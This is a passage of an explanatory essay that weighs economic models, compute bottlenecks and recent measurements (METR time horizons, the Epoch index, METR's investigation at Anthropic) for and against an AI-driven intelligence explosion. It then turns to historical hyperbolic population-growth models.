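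A further difficulty is that the standard model treats a better AI as equivalent to more AIs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. If no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, the model undervalues gains in ability, and the true r is higher. But Ho and Whitfill note that output measured by intelligence instead of efficiency would probably have grown much more slowly, which would lower r.

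### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. He also argues that the hypothesis is such a strong claim that it needs unusually strong support.

Evidence from other technologies supports his first point. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In the growth equation, this means only that β is above zero, and an explosion can still happen if λ is larger. Thorstad's premise about ideas can therefore be true without ruling out an explosion. Ruling one out would take evidence that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than an automated workforce can make up for.

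That workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers leading AI companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

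Twenty million researchers who arrive almost at once may achieve far less than the equation implies. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research input grows by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at the same time. Ho and Whitfill consider the lack of a limit implausible. However many researchers there are, they still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell in which the existing quality of software limits how much a sudden rise in research input can achieve, but it is harder to fit to data.

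The claim that r will stay above 1 while software becomes hundreds of times more efficient goes far beyond the evidence, and Thorstad's demand seems fair there. Chan and colleagues say only that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it, which requires less evidence. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* take a similar position in a note for METR (2026). They find none of the objections overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, though being unable to rule one out is weak evidence that it will happen.

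### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most AI ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI systems doing research would rise quickly while the number of chips barely changed, so each system would have less computing power for its experiments.

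To show how much this could matter, Ho and Whitfill assume that a 1 per cent increase in researchers alone raises research output by only a third of 1 per cent, because computing accounts for the other two-thirds. This divides the effective value of r by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and even the top of the language-model interval falls from 3.21 to about 1.07. On this assumption, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is very unlikely.

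The size of the correction depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists describe this with a parameter, ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, extra researchers always help, though less than they would with extra computers. If ρ is below 0, a fixed supply of computing power caps research output. The table assumes researchers and computing power carry equal weight and the supply of computing power stays the same.

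| Research labour multiplied by | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = −0.2 | Output if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 million | 1,000 times | 24 times | 2.0 times |
| No limit | No limit | 32 times | 2 times |

A forum essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out the economists' argument using the middle case, where ρ is −0.2. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

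A thirtyfold speedup is still large. Suppose progress jumped to 32 times its present speed, and each doubling of efficiency then halved the growth rate, as a β of 1 implies. The first five doublings would take a little over six months, compared with 22.5 at the present pace. Progress would then be back to its present speed and would keep slowing. In this case, the bottleneck rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows a short burst of rapid progress.

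There is little evidence on the value of ρ. The ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of the field without either becoming a hard limit, which counts against a strongly negative value. This argument is weaker if the scarce resource is experiments near the size of the largest training runs, because those get more expensive as the runs grow.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They conclude that an explosion requires labour to replace computing power easily and self-improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues read the available data as showing that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient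 software would not remove the problem, since it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor, and companies would use the freed capacity to train larger models.

No one knows whether experiments must keep growing. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model. But researchers can already predict some results by extrapolating from very small models, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing estimates inconclusive.

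The computing power available for training may also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they match the available computing power. In arbitrary units, with computing power at 10, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100, but improving them further to 1,000 adds nothing until computing power increases. They suggest this limit may not be permanent, because companies have expanded their computers every year, which gave researchers good reason to look for algorithms that suit large machines and little reason to look for others.

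### The slowest link

The economists Charles Jones, whose growth equation these estimates use, and Christopher Tonetti argued in 2026 that the slowest task in a series limits how fast the whole series can be done. For example, if people do a research project's ten tasks one after another and each takes ten days, the project takes 100 days. If AI then does nine of the tasks 100 times as fast, those nine take 0.9 days in total, but the tenth still takes ten. The project now takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast. If AI did the nine tasks a million times as fast, the project would still take just over ten days.

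This weakens the feedback loop as it runs. At the start, making the nine tasks 1 per cent faster shortens the project by about 0.9 per cent. Once they are 100 times as fast, a further 1 per cent speed-up shortens it by less than 0.1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI speeds up the easy parts, then stalls on the rest. A spurt can also end because some parts of a system have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

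AI could also speed up the slow task. If AI cut it from ten days to five, the project would run 20 times as fast as it did at first, and at one day, about 100 times as fast. The overall speedup depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that are hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks those will be.

Some of the slow steps are physical processes. A large training run can last three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another unless developers can keep improving a model they have already trained. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that the length of the development cycle limits acceleration once research is moving fast, and that rising difficulty can end the acceleration later. It also finds that companies that share improvements can together set off a self-amplifying process even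 when none of them could do so alone. Looking at only one laboratory could therefore make such a process seem less likely than it is.

A shortage of data may also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the Internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that pass an automatic check. AI research also provides fast feedback, whereas biologists often have to wait for laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow set of skills that includes improving algorithms. Software and mathematics might then advance quickly while medicine and most of the economy changed much more slowly. That would be a limited intelligence explosion, and it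 might fall well short of a social transition.

### Adding hardware and money

The estimates of r cover only the software loop and assume a fixed supply of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models several research sectors that help one another. For instance, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes faster than exponential if the combined strength of these loops overcomes diminishing returns.

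Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth on their own can be strong enough together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.6 per cent and of hardware progress by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in hardware raises the pace of hardware progress by 0.6 per cent and of software progress by 0.5 per cent. Growth accelerates only if the pace of progress rises by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of improvement. A sector improving alone raises its own pace by only 0.6 per cent, which is too little. If both improve by 1 per cent, the pace in each rises by 1.1 per cent, so growth in both accelerates.

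In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, yet research labour and economic output reach a mathematical singularity within six years. But Ord showed that a minimum generation time would remove the infinity, and hardware has a long generation time because chip factories take years to build. The simulation is better evidence that the feedback loops can reinforce one another than it is for the six-year timing.

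Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In the ten-task project, if the time the slow task takes halves every year, the project's maximum speed doubles every year instead of staying fixed. The result depends on a rate of automation that nobody has measured, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

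Money can also run short, because more capable AI has to earn or attract enough to pay for the next round of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also mention local opposition, reporting that developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, comes to a more moderate conclusion about software alone. They expect a significant extra acceleration around when AI overtakes the best people in broad areas of science and engineering. They reject the views that nothing much will happen and that progress will be extremely fast for a long time. They say guesswork and personal judgement strongly influence their results.

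### Are today's loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. They estimate that gaining one point on the index takes about 15 per cent more software efficiency. They also assume that research input and software efficiency have both been tripling every year. This makes r equal to 1, meaning that 15 per cent more efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a model that is one point better must therefore add at least 15 per cent to research effort, which is the increase needed to gain the next point.

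They then estimate how much each point adds to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is well below 15 per cent.

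Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would mean a return of only about 4 per cent a point. But the 9 per cent return is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising. If the first eight points had made engineers only 1.17 times as productive and the last eight had brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would already be at the threshold. They conclude that the loops are too weak to sustain themselves now but seem to be getting stronger.

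The conclusion also depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table shows what each would imply under their other assumptions, including that research input triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
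| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times (initial training; the figure they used) | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

A gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough under the highest estimate, but far too small under the lowest. In their note for METR, two of the authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

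This result is compatible with the one from Chan and colleagues, who ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. They agree that the gains so far have not reached the threshold, though they think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. But this agreement is weaker evidence because the same few people do much of this research. Davidson worked on the NBER paper, the 22-author paper and the 2025 report with Eth, and Whitfill worked on both sets of estimates with Ho and Wu and on the paper with Cunningham.

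### Three numbers in dispute

Most of the disagreement is about three quantities. The most basic is r, measured with computing power held fixed. People who expect an explosion think r is above 1 and will stay there for many doublings, while sceptics think past growth in computing power has inflated the estimates of r.

They also disagree about ρ, which measures how far researchers can make up for scarce computing power. If ρ is near or above zero, a growing AI workforce would keep adding to progress, but if it is clearly negative, any explosion would be short-lived.

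The third quantity is how much research effort a better model adds. It depends on how much of the work AI can do and how quickly it is taking over the tasks that still slow the rest. Only this one of the three could change greatly within a year or two, because each new model can do more of the research.

AI companies could narrow all three, but they have published almost nothing about how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving teams randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much software progress each team makes. Cunningham and colleagues propose the much cheaper step of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

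## What do measurements of AI progress show so far?

AI is improving faster than it did in 2023, and at Anthropic, AI itself probably accounts for most of the latest speed-up. This is still well short of an intelligence explosion, in which the doubling time would keep shrinking because AI does more and more of the research. Steady exponential progress would not qualify, however fast, because its doubling time is constant. A single drop in the doubling time is harder to interpret, since a new training method or a bigger budget can also cause one.

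On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential progress is a straight line, and a single change of pace is a bend between two straight lines. An explosion would keep curving upwards. Li and colleagues quantify how hard it is to tell a bend from a curve when there are only a few noisy points after the turn.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure. For the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and ran AI models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers then fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour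 horizon therefore has a predicted 50 per cent chance of success on a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself works.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
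| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-3.5, o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The others come from METR, whose March 2026 correction lowers its January values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

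When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its task set in January, it found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A single change of pace would produce this pattern, and so would the shrinking doubling time of an explosion. For example, if a horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that, the average doubling time up to the end of 2025 would be 5.8 months since the start of 2019, 4.7 months since the start of 2023 and 4 months since the start of 2024, because later starting dates include less of the slow period.

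A doubling time that shortened from 2024 to 2025, and again from 2025 to 2026, would be evidence of an explosion. METR's figures don't show this. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is longer than 89 days, though it used the 80 per cent horizon.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, an explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers. A company can multiply its spending on a training method many times while that method takes up a small part of the budget. Once it takes up a large part, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

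### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. The new task set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks remained to show where its ability ended. METR's confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress.

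According to Lee, METR's David Rein stressed that the group's warnings about noise in its figures were serious. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure that first suggested an acceleration can't show whether it has continued.

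The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If a model had a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, its 50 per cent horizon would be about three times its 80 per cent horizon, but here it was nearly eleven times as long. Something other than length must make tasks hard for the model, and some of the tasks it fails are short.

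Horizons also differ by kind of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether a model could do it, though the price should roughly reflect the hours the job takes.

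### The Epoch index and a single bend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Each point stands for roughly the same proportional improvement, so progress is exponential if the index rises by the same number of points each year.

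Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. So the pace nearly doubled once and then stayed about the same.

The two measures could disagree about the same models because they use different scales. If a model has a fixed 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake, its 50 per cent horizon is 6.6 hours. At 95 per cent the horizon is 13.5 hours, and at 99 per cent it is 69 hours. The first five percentage points of improvement double the horizon, and the next four multiply it by five. Steady progress in reliability could therefore look like acceleration on METR's chart.

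The measures also test different skills. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in these fields, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, which suggests steady progress, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data and could have missed an acceleration. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a new way of training on checkable tasks caused much of the change in 2024.

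A single impressive model is also weak evidence. Mythos was above the trend when it came out in spring 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers whether this was a fluke, or whether Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and was catching up. It also notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests the model was about five times as large. If Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount, it had brought future gains forward and could not keep up that pace.

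### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outsiders can't tell from test scores alone how much of a speed-up AI caused. METR therefore sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November. According to extracts from the report in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the staff saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and measures of the company's algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

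Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration.

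If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the original, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. This helps to reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, since the company's total pace could have doubled with AI causing only part of the increase.

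The result depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with released models only, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also had scores for several unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from the 1.7 in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Continuing acceleration would raise the average in this way as newer models are added, but the confidence interval includes both figures, so the rise could be noise.

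METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be wrong, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints them in German. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates seem to have increased again recently, and because the index has sometimes risen less than the models' real-world effects. It may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The last reason is especially important because a company that returns to a normal pace after a slow period will also appear to accelerate. Todd had raised the same possibility in the spring.

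Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

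Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's staff disagreed about the size of the effect. Mowshowitz notes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one.

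Making two years of progress in one year is still far slower than making years of progress in months, so METR's result is better evidence that the feedback loop exists than that it is running away. The result also bears on the dispute about bottlenecks, because METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress in the next twelve months. METR was not confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

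### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The share of work at level AL4, where Claude "leads" under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. *2027*, a post on the blog The Random Archivist, adds that Claude at least collaborated with researchers on more than 90 per cent of the measured tasks, and that about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform.

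Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate Claude's contribution. A constant bias toward high ratings could inflate both figures but could hardly produce so steep a rise, although a bias that grew over time could.

The share of work AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the remaining 74 per cent at their old speed, one task after another. Research would then take 74 per cent of the old time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would increase that speed, and the time people spend supervising Claude would reduce it.

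OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

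By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee. Li and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't measure research labour as the growth equation defines it, because an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the figure as one that spends them making a discovery. OpenAI noted that more computing power had contributed to the increase in activity and that people still had to steer the work.

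OpenAI's safety ratings changed over the same months. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of AI ability that could cause severe harm. One is self-improvement, which might make AI harder for people to control. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three models in that family reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement. According to The Random Archivist, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating on 17 November, the first time a model it had released outside the company received it.

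In one of the tests behind the rating, according to the blog, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 42.87 per cent, making training about 1.75 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not get the rating, cut it by 14.59 per cent, making training about 1.17 times as fast. The runs were short experiments on an H100, a chip that companies use by the thousand to train large models, and the gains may not carry over to the largest training runs.

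Another test, RSI Arena, gave ten AI agents a budget for experiments and asked them to turn a base language model, which has had only its initial training, into an assistant. All ten succeeded. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and a reference assistant.

Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder to automate. A benchmark called TasteVal is meant to measure this kind of research judgement, but the rate of improvement depends heavily on how performance is scored. Performance has recently doubled about every three months when scored by how much experimental computing power good choices save, but every 14.6 months when scored by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget.

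### What researchers report and what trials find

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, researchers are more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. In a simple version, where code accounts for a third of research output and everything else stays constant, eight times the code exactly doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality is easy to doubt, since AI can produce long-winded code with very little effort.

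Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

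METR has its own reasons for distrusting such answers. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time taken by 18 per cent for developers from the original group and by 4 per cent for newly recruited ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out of a trial that sometimes forbids it.

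These trials used models from 2025, and their subjects didn't work at AI companies, so the results can't refute a doubling at Anthropic in late 2026. But they show why METR relied more on the models' progress than on what people said about their own work.

### Mathematical results as evidence

AI has produced its most impressive research results in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a mathematical singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Li and colleagues report that the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as apparently settled, although its own evaluation would take time. The result does not cover fluids with no outside force.

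On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, the maintainers withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error.

Results like these are evidence that AI can do more than assist with routine steps, but they are less useful for measuring acceleration. A collection of papers released on one day shows what a model can do, not how quickly its ability is growing, and the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how many important ideas they contain. Mathematics also has an advantage over much AI research, because a proof can be checked without an expensive experiment. And a theorem about fluids contributes to Good's loop only if it helps to build a better AI system.

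### The evidence against an explosion

Direct attempts to have AI do open-ended research have gone less well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models, but the results fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

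The writer Ramez Naam (2026) made a related criticism in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, using the companies' own data. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its researchers were using agents more and more. His article appeared before METR's report, which covers a different company and well-specified tasks, so both can be right. A company could complete checkable work twice as fast while its models got no better at open-ended work. If open-ended work limits the pace of research, the feedback loop will stall.

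El Louadi (2025) raised a broader objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a sceptical review dated 30 November 2025. He argued that no system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, that people had designed every major new architecture, and that progress had no inflection point. He also argued that returns were falling. Annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

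Neither of El Louadi's charts can support that much. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach the top, whatever happens to their ability. He calculated the line that shows no inflection point from the growth of training compute and a formula that converts compute into expected performance, not from test results. The line would stay smooth even if AI had begun to speed up research, because it leaves out every improvement that doesn't come from more compute.

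Some of the scepticism from 2025 is also out of date. Around the release of GPT-5 that year, Ege Erdil, co-founder of the training-data company Mechanize, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously. On RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks, models at the time outperformed people for the first two hours but then fell behind. By May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged.

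El Louadi's claim that companies make progress simply by adding resources no longer fits Anthropic, if METR is right that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. His claim about autonomy has held up better. According to McCandlish's summary of the report, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

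## Does the long history of growth point to a singularity?

Measurements of AI cover only a few years, too short a period to show what kind of curve progress follows. Some researchers have looked instead at population and economic output over thousands of years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula in *Science* that predicted the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people.

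### Von Foerster's doomsday

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the years left before 2026.87 halve. The decimal falls in mid-November, but the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when von Foerster's paper came out that he did not believe the population would literally become infinite.

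The table compares the formula with population estimates. The estimates up to 1950 are those listed by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, and the 2023 figure is the World Bank's, as used by Yakovenko.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million |
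| 1850 | 1.07 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 1950 | 2.43 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | about 3.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion |
| 2023 | 46.9 billion | 8.06 billion |

In 1960 the real population was about 8 per cent above the formula's figure. The formula predicted population well for longer than its critics expected. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the point where population fell behind the curve to about 1993. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the real population.

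World population stopped following the formula because birth rates fell. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In the formula, growth keeps speeding up, because the yearly rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. That rate is 1.7 per cent in 1968, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Real growth was still faster than the formula's in 1968, so the actual population stayed above the formula's for about 25 years after growth began to slow.

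The curve would have failed even if birth rates had stayed high. By 2020 it required the population to double in about three and a half years, and children don't grow up and have children that fast. Ord's result about generation times in AI research therefore applies to people too.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the human population grew this way because people communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population copes better with nature. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned a similar idea into an economic model with two assumptions. The first is that everybody can use an invention once somebody has made it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can feed, and any improvement soon leads to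 more people instead of richer ones.

In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, P, and the population is proportional to technology. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its own size:

(dP/dt) / P = g · P, or dP/dt = g · P²

Here g is a constant. When the population doubles, its growth rate also doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, and the doubling times form the same halving series as in Solomonoff's model.

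Kremer tested the idea on societies that had no contact with one another for thousands of years and found that those with larger initial populations had advanced faster. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the mechanism. However, there were few such societies, and they differed in many ways besides population.

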